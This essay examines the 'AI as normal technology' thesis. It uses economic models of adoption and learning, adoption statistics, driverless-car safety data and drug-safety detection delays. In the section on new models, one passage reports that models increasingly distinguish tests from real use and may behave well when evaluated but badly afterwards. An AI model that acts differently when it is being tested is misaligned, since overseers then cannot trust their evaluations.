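Narayanan and Kapoor's core claim is that AI's benefits and harms arise when people deploy it, so people have many opportunities to shape them. They describe this claim as almost tautological to those who share it. Some critics reply that no evidence could refute the thesis if "normal" technology is compatible with both fast and slow adoption, and with both large and small harms.

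Ohm sees an advantage in the label, because it puts the burden of proof on those who expect AI to be unlike every earlier technology. This is a reasonable starting point, but it leaves open what would count as proof.

The authors named the adoption rate of new AI applications as a key measure to watch, and in 2025 they predicted that the world would look much the same in 2027. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* acknowledges that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems repeatedly build better AI systems. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) likewise defends the framework "unless and until" such a discontinuity occurs.

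AI is already speeding up its own development. The evaluation organisation METR estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores rose as much in one year as they previously would have in two, according to *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026). METR attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI help with writing code, with substantial uncertainty. Anthropic commissioned METR's report and redacted the evidence that METR found most useful.

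This result concerns invention, while the thesis is mostly about what happens afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor say that even recursive self-improvement would not remove the obstacles outside the laboratory. If they are right, recursive self-improvement would be a warning sign for the thesis rather than a refutation. The thesis would be more clearly refuted if hospitals, banks and other cautious organisations rapidly handed important decisions to AI.

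*Lab vs. Life*, an analysis of the thesis that institutions can keep up, describes how AI deployment might outpace them. Earlier technologies forced firms to reorganise, but a sufficiently flexible AI might fit into existing jobs. Firms that ignored the rules, as Uber ignored taxi laws, might also drive more careful competitors out of business. The thesis therefore depends partly on companies and governments choosing to keep people in charge.

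In *AI is not a normal technology*, the blogger theahura (2026) writes that the only fundamental disagreement left is whether AI will eventually do everything a person can do, only better, and sees no reason why it could not. But regulation could delay the use of even an AI that capable. A brilliant surgeon still needs a licence, and regulators could require years of trials for an AI surgeon, however skilled it was.

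### Where the predictions differ

Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, summarises the opposing view as the belief that recursive self-improvement, superintelligence and a transformed world will follow one another within years. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, dates part of this sequence.

| Question | Narayanan and Kapoor | Their opponents |
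|---|---|---|
| What happens if AI automates AI research? | Obstacles outside the laboratory still slow its effects | Progress speeds up dramatically and soon produces superintelligence |
| How capable will AI become? | No meaningful advantage over trained people in forecasting geopolitical events or persuading people to act against their own interests | At least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly in 2027 (Patel) |
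| How quickly will it transform society? | Over decades | Very soon after superintelligence arrives, perhaps with a century of progress in a decade (Williams) |

Patel's forecast could come true without refuting the prediction about forecasting and persuasion, because AI could match the best experts without surpassing them. But it would create a good test of the claim that matters most here, that institutions slow the deployment of AI. If AI matched the best doctors but hospitals still took many years to let it treat patients unsupervised, Narayanan and Kapoor would be right about the limits on deployment in medicine. Meanwhile, people could follow a chatbot's medical advice at home, where those limits do not apply.

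## Does wider use reveal harms sooner?

Because nobody yet knows how much harm AI will do, some people want it to spread slowly and others want it to spread quickly. They disagree about how society will learn about the harm. If the evidence will emerge with time, society can wait for it before exposing many people. If it will emerge only through use, people learn nothing by waiting and get the benefits later. Economists have modelled both cases.

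### Knowledge that comes with time

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) describes an economy in which each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may be dangerous, in which case a disaster strikes at a random date and damages every sector using it. Some of those sectors can then switch back, but others cannot.

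A planner who decides how fast to adopt starts with a probability μ that a disaster will ever happen. If one is coming, it arrives at a rate λ per year. Each year without a disaster is therefore weak evidence of safety, and by Bayes' rule μ falls:

**dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ)**

In the numerical example, μ, the probability that a disaster is coming, starts at 20%. The arrival rate λ is 0.05 per year, so if a disaster is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. After 20 years without a disaster, μ has fallen to about 8%, and after 40 to about 3%.

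A sector should switch once its immediate gain exceeds the expected loss from getting stuck. The probability of getting stuck in a given year is μλη, where η is the chance that a sector cannot switch back. If η is one half, that probability is 0.5% at the start and about 0.2% after 20 quiet years. These probabilities are small, but a stuck sector suffers the damage permanently.

The result depends on λ being the same however many sectors have switched. The planner would learn just as fast if nobody used the technology, so holding back reduces output without slowing learning. The best policy is to begin with the sectors where a disaster would do least damage and add others as confidence grows. In the example, the old technology grows by 2% a year. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6% a year and almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8%. Faster progress makes slower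 adoption optimal here because Acemoglu and Lensman assume that the damage grows with the technology's capabilities. In sectors where the damage would be smaller than the benefits, faster progress makes more adoption optimal.

The 40-year figure depends heavily on the example's assumption that both technologies have the same quality in year zero, which means early adopters would gain almost nothing. By the paper's formula, no sector should switch for roughly the first 18 years in the slower-growing case. A technology that was already much better at release would justify a shorter wait.

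Acemoglu and Lensman defend their assumption about learning by arguing that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. This is plausible for some harms. For example, researchers can test whether a model helps with cyberattacks before anyone buys it. But Acemoglu and Lensman also call the assumption a simplification and accept that early adoption might help people learn, which could justify trying the technology in a few sectors first.

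Time also helps only if people use it. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) describes a scenario, based on the AI Futures Project's judgments, in which a regulator promises to keep the risk of catastrophe near 1% a month and to delay AI development by no more than a year. The regulator can keep both promises only if a month of safety research provides at least 57% as much protection as the scenario assumes. Nobody has measured how much protection it provides.

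### Knowledge that comes with use

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls learning about a technology's harms without deploying it "lab learning" and doubts that it works for many of AI's harms. For instance, generative AI might demotivate students by making their work harder to assess, but it could also give them personal tutors. Researchers can measure the direct effects in a lab, but they cannot observe there how schools and students will adjust over several years.

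His model has two periods. In the first, a planner chooses a level of adoption x₁ between 0 and 1. Each unit of adoption brings a benefit b and, if AI is harmful, damage d, which is larger than b. The planner's prior probability that AI is harmful is μ, and the second period is discounted slightly, by a factor δ. If AI is harmful, the planner finds out by the end of the first period with probability x₁, so wider adoption makes discovery more likely and full adoption makes it certain.

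Without learning, each period of full adoption is worth b − μd on average, so the planner should adopt AI only if μ is below b/d.

Now suppose that the planner can learn from use and can reverse adoption. If everyone adopts at once, the first period is still worth b − μd. With probability 1 − μ, AI proves safe and the second period is worth b. With probability μ, it proves harmful, the planner stops it, and the second period is worth nothing. The total is:

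**V = (b − μd) + δ(1 − μ)b**

This is at least zero, and so at least as good as never adopting, when:

**μ ≤ (1 + δ)b / (d + δb)**

With b = 1, d = 4 and δ = 0.9, the threshold is 0.39, compared with 0.25 without learning. A planner who puts the probability of harm at 30% expects to lose 0.2 in the first period but gain 0.63 in the second, because the planner can stop if AI proves harmful. Adopting AI is therefore worthwhile as an experiment, despite the expected initial loss. Starting on a smaller scale would be worse in this model because the planner would be less likely to discover whether AI is harmful.

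If adoption is irreversible, whatever the planner adopts in the first period stays in use in the second. As long as good news would lead to full adoption, the expected value becomes:

**V = (x₁ + δ)(b − μd) + δμ(d − b)x₁(1 − x₁)**

The second term is the value of learning. It is zero if x₁ is 0, because the planner learns nothing, and also if x₁ is 1, because nothing remains to hold back. Setting the derivative with respect to x₁ to zero gives the best starting level:

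**x₁ = 1/2 + (b − μd) / (2δμ(d − b))**

With the same numbers, full adoption is best only up to μ = 0.15. At μ = 0.2 the planner should start at about 69%, and above roughly 0.29 should not start at all. (The draft misprints some of these formulas. It has d − δb in the denominator of the reversible threshold, for example, but its own payoffs give d + δb.)

The table gives the best level of adoption in the first period. The last column is for the case where a laboratory has a 50% chance of finding the harm without any adoption.

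| Prior probability of harm | No learning | Learning from use, reversible | Learning from use, irreversible | Lab learning, irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 20% | 100% | 100% | 69% | 0% |
| 27% | 0% | 100% | 45% | 0% |
| 35% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

In the second row, the planner's beliefs about harm are the same throughout, but the best starting level ranges from nothing to everyone.

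Gans (2025), the published version, likewise concludes that learning by doing generally favours faster adoption, especially if adoption is reversible. His practical advice is more cautious. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), he writes that the unintended consequences of technology are often hard to reverse, and he recommends small-scale experiments and reforms that would make AI adoption easier to undo.

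### Adding slow institutions to the model

Gans's planner stops a harmful technology as soon as the harm comes to light. Real institutions have decision and implementation delays, which are easy to add to the reversible case. Suppose that use continues for a fraction s of the second period before anyone stops it. The threshold for full adoption to beat no adoption becomes:

**μ ≤ (1 + δ)b / (d + δb + δs(d − b))**

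With the same numbers, the threshold falls from 0.39 to 0.30 if stopping the harm takes half the period. If it takes the whole period, the threshold is 0.25, the same as without learning.

Poor detection has the same effect. If full adoption leaves a 50% chance that nobody notices the harm, the threshold is again 0.30, because in this model overlooking half the harms does as much damage as taking half the period to stop them.

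The case for deploying quickly in order to learn depends on institutions being able to correct the harms they discover. Someone can agree with Gans that only use reveals harm and still reject rapid adoption because they believe institutions cannot keep up. Trust in institutions to act quickly is a good reason to favour rapid adoption, provided that the product is easy to withdraw.

### Limited releases and speed limits

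OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that the only way to address AI's risks is to "ship product and learn". In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) quote him but propose that a regulator either allow a full release or require the developer to try the product on a limited number of users first. The regulator would then use the results to approve or withdraw the product. The paper cites Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic restricted the release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026 to learn about the risks before releasing it more widely.

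In their model, the more users a trial includes, the more likely it is to produce information, until it reaches a number at which information is certain. If that number is small, a trial can provide most of the knowledge with a fraction of the harm. If it is close to the whole population, the regulator again faces the situation Gans models.

In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model a firm that decides in each period how far to scale up a technology, and that learns both from the scale it has reached and from the passage of time. The regulator knows no more than the firm and may know much less. It also doesn't know how the firm learns, so Koh and Sanguanmoo look for the policy that gives society the best result in the worst case.

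They find that an adaptive speed limit does this. The regulator works out how fast it would scale up the technology itself, using only the information it has. It caps the firm at that pace and resets the cap as evidence arrives. Below the cap, the firm pays no tax and can go as slowly as it likes. This works because the firm is keener to expand than society is, so if the firm wants to hold back, given what it knows, society should want that too.

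For the dosing app, a regulator might allow 10,000 users at first and raise the cap every few months as long as the poison helpline receives no reports of problems. If reports came in, the regulator would keep the cap where it was until someone had investigated them.

Koh and Sanguanmoo also prove that, among policies with the same worst-case guarantee, this is the only one a regulator would never have reason to abandon partway through. This result holds when the technology has a finite number of possible scales.

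The proof rests on several assumptions:

- the firm can never scale the technology back down;
- the technology is either good or bad, and greater scale makes a good one better and a bad one worse;
- the firm knows at least as much as the regulator;
- the firm is more willing than society to gamble, because it bears less of the harm or captures more of the gains;
- the regulator can enforce the cap.

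The most important assumption is that expansion is irreversible. Going slowly is valuable because it keeps open the option of staying small, and a firm that could shrink again at no cost would have that option anyway. The assumption fits downloaded models much better than models that a company can switch off.

The regulator must also be able to move the cap when the evidence changes. A limit that took two years of rulemaking to change would hardly be adaptive. An earlier paper, *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024), covers a regulator whose beliefs stay fixed, which it treats as an approximation of the short run, when companies learn faster than regulators can respond. The best policy then includes a fixed quota. The paper's main concern is a developer who grows slightly more confident with every month that passes without a disaster. That confidence may be enough to keep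 the developer going without being enough to satisfy a regulator who had seen the same evidence.

Neither paper settles where a limit on AI should be. In the 2026 paper, Koh and Sanguanmoo say that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in large AI training runs looks premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and scaling them up has taught people a great deal.

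### How much use is enough?

If each use of a product causes a harm with probability p, the probability that n uses pass without harm is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% at n ≈ 3/p when p is small, because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3. A 95% chance of seeing a harm that happens once in 10,000 uses therefore requires about 30,000 uses.

The dosing app causes one overdose per 10,000 user-years. A trial with 1,000 parents would have to run for 30 years to have a 95% chance of including an overdose, while a million users would reach the same chance in 11 days. Gans is right that small trials are a poor substitute for wide use when harms are this rare, unless a tester thinks of the fault.

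The calculation covers only whether a harm occurs, not whether anyone notices it. A few cases may be enough for somebody to recognise a distinctive harm. It is much harder to notice that a product has made a familiar harm slightly more common.

Suppose that an AI companion raises by 10% the rate of an outcome that already strikes 10 in 100,000 people a year, which is roughly the suicide rate in many countries. The standard formula for comparing two rates, with a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference, is:

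**n = 7.85 × (r₁ + r₂) / (r₁ − r₂)²**

Here r₁ and r₂ are the annual rates among users and non-users, and n is the number of person-years that researchers need in each group, which is about 16 million. They would then expect around 1,810 cases among users and 1,650 among non-users. If the companion doubled the rate instead, they would need about 235,000 person-years in each group.

A product with 400 million users accumulates 16 million person-years of use in about two weeks, which is enough use to study. But the company has the records of who used the product, and health authorities have the records of who died, so researchers need to link the two. Without that link, the extra 160 deaths would go unnoticed among the others.

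Even linked records may mislead. Lonely people may be more likely both to use an AI companion and to harm themselves, which could easily produce a 10% difference in self-harm between users and non-users even if the product had no effect. A larger sample would only measure that misleading difference more precisely. Researchers could avoid this problem if the company gave access to a randomly chosen group first and to everyone else later. Once everyone has the product, there are no non-users left for comparison. Gans's assumption that full adoption reveals the truth for certain is therefore too strong for harms of this kind, and researchers could learn more from a staggered release than from an immediate one.

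### The driverless car test

Driverless cars provide a rare chance to check such calculations against a decade of use. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock asked how far driverless cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. Human drivers in the United States were involved in about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports that developers would need 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that driverless cars were no worse. This figure matches the 3/p rule, since 3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million is about 275 million.

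In a RAND statement quoted by Fortune (2016), Paddock said that no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million miles, and that even 10 million would be too few to draw statistical conclusions about safety. The RAND report concluded that existing fleets would need tens or even hundreds of years to drive the required distance, so developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release.

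By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven more than 270 million miles with no human driver, mostly by expanding its service to the public. In this case wider use produced evidence sooner, but passengers were already riding in the cars before that evidence was available.

The evidence on injuries is now strong. Waymo compares its crashes, regardless of fault, with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The Waymo safety data give the reductions, and readers can estimate the numbers of crashes from them.

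| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | about 1,025 | about 185 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed | about 435 | about 78 | 82% |
| Serious injury or worse | about 58 | about 3 | 95% |

On these figures, human drivers would have an injury crash about once every 265,000 miles. By the 3/p rule, cars as dangerous as human drivers would very probably have one within 800,000 miles. Evidence about injuries therefore starts to accumulate several hundred times sooner than evidence about deaths. Insurers also benefit from this difference, because they use past claims to set prices.

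Waymo did this analysis itself, but it reports its crashes to federal authorities, and the research has passed peer review, according to Quartz (2026). Quartz also notes that the cars drive only on urban roads Waymo has already mapped. Outside scrutiny has been fairly favourable. Understanding AI reviewed 45 of Waymo's most serious crashes, and the one most clearly Waymo's fault involved a wheel coming off rather than a software error.

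The evidence on deaths is weaker than the closeness of 270 and 275 million miles suggests, because RAND's figure applies only if there are no fatal crashes. With one fatal crash, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles, and with two, to about 580 million. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) gives a method for handling up to ten fatal crashes. It also cites RAND's estimate that demonstrating a 20% improvement on human drivers would take 5 billion miles, or about 24 years at Waymo's rate of about 4 million miles a week. The national death rate is also a poor benchmark for city driving because it includes deaths on rural highways.

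RAND's calculation also treats every mile as a test of the same driver, but Waymo's 270 million miles come from many versions of its software. Waymo (2026) put the total at 220 million at the end of March 2026, so the fleet drove about 50 million miles in the next three months. A version used for those three months would have had about a 58% chance of causing no deaths, even if it were exactly as dangerous as an average human driver. At this pace, a single version would need about 16 months to reach 275 million miles.

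If each version is at least as safe as the last, the combined record understates how safe the cars now are. But an update can introduce a new fault, and miles driven before the update provide no evidence about it. Phil Koopman, an expert on the safety of driverless cars, calls the RAND calculation dated because researchers have since explored many of its limits. Ladkin (2025) quotes him in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* and adds that aerospace researchers had studied the same problem almost 25 years before RAND.

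Chatbots accumulate use far faster than cars, so people can discover a frequent, immediate harm before a company replaces the version that causes it. But companies can also replace versions quickly, which limits what anyone can learn about the rarer harms of a particular version.

### Harms that take years to appear

Extra users do not reveal a harm sooner if it develops slowly in each person. A million people who use a chatbot for a month provide about 83,000 person-years of use, but no evidence of what happens after two years. In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, some side effects become visible only after enough time has passed, whatever the scale.

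Suppose relying on a chatbot damages people's ability to do their jobs, but only after two years. If the chatbot starts with a million users and the number doubles every six months, 16 million people will be using it when the first cases appear. Faster growth would expose more people by then without making the first cases appear any sooner. A company could get an earlier warning by giving the chatbot to a small group two years before everyone else and tracking the effects.

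## How fast AI reaches the people it could harm

The six-month doubling of users in the dosing example was an assumption. How fast real AI products spread depends on what one counts. A company may release a new model every few months. Somebody can try it the same evening, but an employer may need years to build it into daily work, and a bank may wait even longer before letting it refuse a loan. People often cite the speed of one of these four steps when their argument depends on another.

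### First use by individuals

By May 2026, 62% of Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI (AI that produces text, images or other media), and 45% of those with jobs used it for work, according to *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026). The researchers question about 5,000 people online each quarter and weight the answers to match official population statistics. They treat their figures as a lower bound because people may not notice AI inside other software.

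*Americans and AI 2026*, a Pew Research Center survey report (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), found that about half of US adults used chatbots in February. Roughly three quarters of people aged 65 and over never use them. The survey did not cover children.

OpenAI's counts are global and less precise. ChatGPT had more than 700 million weekly users in July 2025, 900 million in late February 2026 (CTV News) and 1.2 billion by 29 September (OpenAI, *DevDay 2026 Recap*, 2026). A 2025 OpenAI study counted accounts and browser cookies rather than people, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users*. Someone with a work account, a personal account and a logged-out phone could therefore be counted three times.

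If the overcounting stayed roughly constant, the number of users doubled about every 18 months. Under the formula for accumulated harm, taking three years instead of one to correct a fault would then multiply the harm by about 5, compared with 21 in the dosing example. But ChatGPT is already so large that a fault seriously harming one user in 10,000 each year would harm up to 120,000 people a year, even without new users.

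Generative AI has reached people faster than the internet or the personal computer did. By August 2024, 21 months after ChatGPT's launch, nearly 40% of US adults under 65 had used it. The internet had reached 20% after two years, and the personal computer had reached 20% after three, the earliest point that researchers could measure (Harvard Gazette, 2024). After about three years, generative AI had reached 54.6% (St. Louis Fed, 2025).

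The comparison is slightly uneven because a computer cost well over a thousand dollars, while a chatbot is free and runs on a phone people already own. At work, generative AI has spread only about as fast as the computer did. But the reason chatbots spread quickly makes no difference to the people they harm.

Adoption is also uneven. Bengio and colleagues put it above 50% in some countries but probably below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Institutions in the low-adoption regions could learn from harms elsewhere before most of their own citizens are exposed.

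The speed of AI adoption in the United States supports the view that institutions will fall behind. Most US adults under 65 began using generative AI within three and a half years, while the EU's AI Act will have taken more than six years from its first draft until its main duties for high-risk systems apply.

### Routine use in organisations

Estimates of how many firms use AI run from about a quarter to more than two thirds, mainly because researchers count different things.

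The official US figure for business use of AI comes from the Census Bureau, which sends a survey to about 200,000 businesses every two weeks. The survey asks whether they used AI in any business function in the last two weeks (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). The share who said yes rose from 17.3% in November 2025 to 25.0% a year later, according to the Census series reproduced in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*.

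Changes in wording make longer comparisons difficult. The bureau used to ask only about AI in producing goods or services. Tabarrok (2026) notes in *AI and Employment* that the share reporting use rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% in late 2025, then jumped to about 18% when the bureau broadened the question. In October 2026 the bureau replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" to comply with an executive order. Reported use fell from 24.6% to 24.2% in the next survey before rising again.

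There are other ways to measure AI adoption. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census Bureau working paper, weights firms by number of employees. Ramp, which provides payment cards to businesses, counts the customers that paid for an AI product during the month. Benaich (2026), in *AI adoption in 2026*, compares Ramp's measure with survey results. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, UK, Germany and Australia. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, uses a survey of US business leaders to estimate how many people work for firms that have adopted AI.

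| What researchers counted | Share | Date |
|---|---|---|
| US firms that used AI in the last two weeks | 25% | Late October 2026 |
| The same, for firms with at least 250 employees | 41% | Average to early October 2026 |
| US firms that used AI, weighted by employment | 32% | November 2025 to January 2026 |
| Ramp customers that paid for AI | 56% | September 2026 |
| Firms in four countries that actively use AI, according to executives | 69% | Published February 2026 |
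| US workers whose employer has adopted AI | 78% | November 2025 |

Suppose that nine shops employ 10 people each and one company employs 910. If only the company adopts AI, 10% of firms use it, but 91% of workers are employed by a firm that does. Neither figure measures how many of the 910 use the software themselves.

Most firms that use AI use it narrowly. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) reports that 57% of these firms use it in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing, and that 66% use it only to help workers with tasks, not to take tasks over. Yotzov and colleagues surveyed executives and found that nine in ten saw no effect from AI on employment or productivity over the previous three years.

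The speed of AI adoption so far favours the view that institutions can keep up, but only narrowly. At the past year's pace, the share of US firms using AI would double in a little under two years, and many rules take longer than that.

Regulators can at least anticipate some of the growth in AI use. From December 2025 to early May 2026, between 20% and 23% of firms expected to be using AI within six months, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). The actual share was about 21% six months after the first date and about 25% six months after the second.

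### Decisions with serious consequences

*AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (Yu, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) studies the annual reports that large listed companies file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The law forbids materially misleading statements in these reports, so they should contain less hype than press releases. A language model scored each firm's passages about AI from 1 (no sign of adoption) to 5 (AI deeply embedded across the business).

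In 2025, 11% of the firms scored 5. Another 10% scored 4, meaning they used AI in production and expected it to save or earn money. Only 5% scored 4 or 5 in 2022. Two thirds of the 2025 adopters were technology firms.

Firms that make serious decisions about people were mostly further behind. The published percentages imply that one of 13 banks and two of 23 insurers scored 4, and none scored 5. Health companies had gone further, with nine of 35 scoring 4 and two scoring 5, but this group includes equipment makers.

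These scores probably understate how many people AI already affects. Eleven of the 13 banks scored 3, which the researchers label "pilot" although it includes AI already running in particular products. The payments company Fiserv scored 3 for 2024 while using AI for customer service and fraud prevention. A fraud filter can wrongly block someone's card even if the company does not expect it to raise profits. The scores also do not distinguish between a bank that uses AI to refuse loans and one that uses it to answer the phone.

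Data on clinical work have similar problems. In late October 2026, 25.3% of health care and social assistance businesses used AI, almost the same as the figure for all firms. But this sector includes child-care centres, and a clinic that used AI only to write appointment letters would count as a user. Bick and colleagues found no use of generative AI for collecting specimens from patients, measuring them or assisting with medical procedures. This is weak evidence of caution, because a chatbot can't do physical tasks such as drawing blood.

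None of these sources reports how many job applicants, benefit claimants, borrowers or suspects AI assessed last year. An investigator who received 50 complaints about a hiring tool would need to know how many applicants it had assessed to tell whether 50 was a lot. The available figures favour the view that institutions have time, but only weakly, because they leave out the number of people assessed, which matters most.

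People also use AI in serious personal matters. Gottfried and colleagues found that one in ten US adults, or roughly 27 million people, used chatbots for emotional support. Up to a quarter used them for medical advice. No organisation has to approve these uses, so AI can begin to have serious consequences almost as quickly as people start using it.

### Why use can be wide but shallow

Bick and colleagues call current adoption "widespread but shallow". In four out of five occupations, more than 20% of workers use generative AI, but the share exceeds 70% in only about one in six. The share doesn't reach 70% for any task. People who do nearly the same work often differ in whether they use AI.

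One explanation is that learning to use AI takes effort, so workers start with a task where the benefit is obvious and then try it on others. Bick and colleagues found that experienced users do apply AI to more tasks. Confidential data and worries about liability may hold other workers back. If learning is the main obstacle, users should keep applying AI to more tasks even after the number of users stops growing.

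For now, many users spend little time on AI. The executives in the four-country survey averaged 1.5 hours a week. Tom's Hardware reported that half of the 23,717 US employees Gallup surveyed in February 2026 used AI at work, but only 13% used it daily.

Researchers measure how often people use AI less reliably than how many people use it. About half of chatbot users are daily users, according to Pew, but only a quarter of generative AI users are, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* (2026). Differences in wording may explain some of this gap, but it is large for anyone estimating exposure.

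Harm can depend heavily on how much each person uses AI. Suppose that 90 people use a chatbot for half an hour a week and 10 people use it for ten hours a week. The heavy users account for 100 of the 145 hours, so if harm is proportional to time, they suffer more than two thirds of it. If only heavy use is harmful, as seems plausible for emotional dependence, they suffer all of it, and a count of 100 users overstates the number of people exposed to harm tenfold. In the Pew survey, 4% of adults used chatbots almost constantly.

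Counting users understates exposure when AI helps to make decisions about other people. A recruiter who uses AI to screen 5,000 applicants is one user, but a biased tool could harm any of the applicants, including those who have never used AI. The best measure of exposure is therefore the number of decisions for a hiring tool, hours of use for a companion app and questions about doses for a dosing app.

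Hours of use will become a poorer measure as people hand more work to AI agents, since five minutes of instructions can start a night of unattended work.

### New models and old evidence

OpenAI offered four versions of its GPT model in about half a year. In spring 2026, when ChatGPT had a little over 900 million weekly users, OpenAI was promoting GPT-5.4. By early August it was cutting prices for GPT-5.6, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Hits 1 Billion Active Users, 2 Million Businesses* (2026). By the end of September it was offering GPT-6 Astra and had just released GPT-6.1 Sol, which was nearly as capable at a fifth of the price, according to a Chinese report on the launch, 凤凰网's *OpenAI年度发布会实录* (2026).

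Old versions usually stay in use longer than this pace suggests, because companies offer several at once. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and removed it from ChatGPT in August 2025, when GPT-5 came out. Users complained, and the company restored it for paying customers within days, then withdrew it in February 2026, 21 months after its release. Even so, a three-year lawsuit may concern a model that the public can no longer use.

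Research can fall behind in the same way. If a study takes two years from first participant to publication, and a new version of the model appears every two months, the results will describe a version about a dozen releases old.

Whether the results apply to later models depends on what caused the harm. If the dosing app confused pounds with kilograms because of a quirk in one model, the next model may not share that quirk but may have another. If children fell ill because their parents trusted any confident answer, the problem could outlast many models. Researchers can therefore learn more about later versions by working out why one caused harm than by only counting the cases.

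Companies can test each new version before release, but Bengio and colleagues report that these tests have become less reliable. Models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so a model might behave well in the test and badly afterwards. Institutions therefore depend more on evidence from actual use, which may be out of date by the time it arrives.

The pace of new releases supports a pessimistic view of institutional correction when a rule or finding concerns a particular version of a model. It matters less for general duties such as reasonable care. A new version can also help users if it removes a fault, since developers can sometimes fix a model long before a regulator orders them to.

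Retiring a model can make it harder to trace harm back to it. Once a company withdraws the model, outsiders cannot reproduce its errors unless the company has kept a copy and lets them use it. Downloadable models do not have this problem, because anyone can save the version that caused the harm.

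## How long harms go unnoticed or unreported

Researchers have measured how long harms go unnoticed most thoroughly in medicine, where the law requires companies to report harm and regulators keep the records. Even there, harm often goes unnoticed for years. Most AI products have no comparable system, so their harms will probably go unnoticed for at least as long, unless those harms are easier to see.

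### Prescription drugs

*Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing, Shah and colleagues, 2017) tracked all 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010 for safety withdrawals, new boxed warnings (the most prominent kind on a US drug label) and FDA safety communications. Over a median follow-up of 11.7 years, 71 of the drugs (32%) had at least one of these events. The median time from approval to the first event was 4.2 years.

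Those 4.2 years include both the time it took anyone to notice a problem and the time the FDA took to decide. Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016) separate the two in *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*. They identified drugs that regulators or manufacturers had withdrawn, nearly all between 1953 and 2013, and searched the medical literature for the first report of the reaction that led to each withdrawal.

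| Median interval | All 462 drugs | 286 drugs launched after 1960 |
|---|---|---|
| Launch to first reported reaction | 8 years | 4 years |
| First report to first withdrawal | 6 years | 3 years |
| Launch to first withdrawal | 18 years | 10 years |

(The medians of two intervals need not add up to the median of the whole.)

The first row comes closest to measuring detection delay, although it counts from launch rather than from the first injury. Among drugs launched after 1960, a quarter had a report within about a year, but 31% had none for at least five years.

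First reports have come sooner for newer drugs, which Onakpoya and colleagues attribute mainly to better monitoring. Some of the improvement may instead reflect which drugs the study could include. A drug launched in 2005 could enter the study only if it was withdrawn within about eight years, while a drug launched in 1965 had almost half a century. Newer drugs with long delays are therefore missing from the data, which would make delays appear to shrink even if nothing had changed.

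Drugs whose side effects were reported early stayed on the market just as long after the first report as drugs whose side effects were reported late.

In 71% of the withdrawals, the best evidence was case reports, in which doctors describe what happened to individual patients. These work well for distinctive injuries. A doctor who sees sudden liver failure in a healthy 30-year-old will ask what the patient has been taking. But a doctor treating a heart attack in a 70-year-old has little reason to suspect a painkiller. The manufacturer of the painkiller Vioxx withdrew it in 2004, five years after its launch, when a trial comparing it with a placebo showed that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

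Downing and colleagues also found that safety events were about twice as frequent for drugs with accelerated approval, which the FDA can grant on less complete evidence. Psychiatric drugs had nearly four times as many events as other drugs. Companies release AI companions and chatbots without any comparable trials, so more is left to discover after release.

A newer study, *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, covers 52 cancer drugs approved from 2011 to 2020. The median time to the first safety action was 2.2 years, which suggests faster detection than in the earlier study by Downing and colleagues. However, most of these actions were ordinary new warnings on the label, which the earlier study did not count.

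### Medical devices

Medical device manufacturers in the United States generally have 30 days to tell the FDA about a death, serious injury or malfunction. BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* gives the results of a 2025 BMJ study of whether they meet this deadline. The study used 4.4 million reports from September 2019 to December 2022 and compared when the manufacturer said it had learned of the event with when the FDA received the report.

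| When the FDA received the report | Share of reports |
|---|---|
| Within 30 days | 71% |
| After 31 to 180 days | 4.5% |
| After more than 180 days | 9.1% |
| Unknown, because dates were missing or invalid | 15.5% |

The late reports included 1,004 deaths. Three manufacturers and 13 devices accounted for more than half of the late reports. About 600,000 reports were definitely late, while BMJ Group's headline figure of more than 1.2 million also counts reports with missing or invalid dates.

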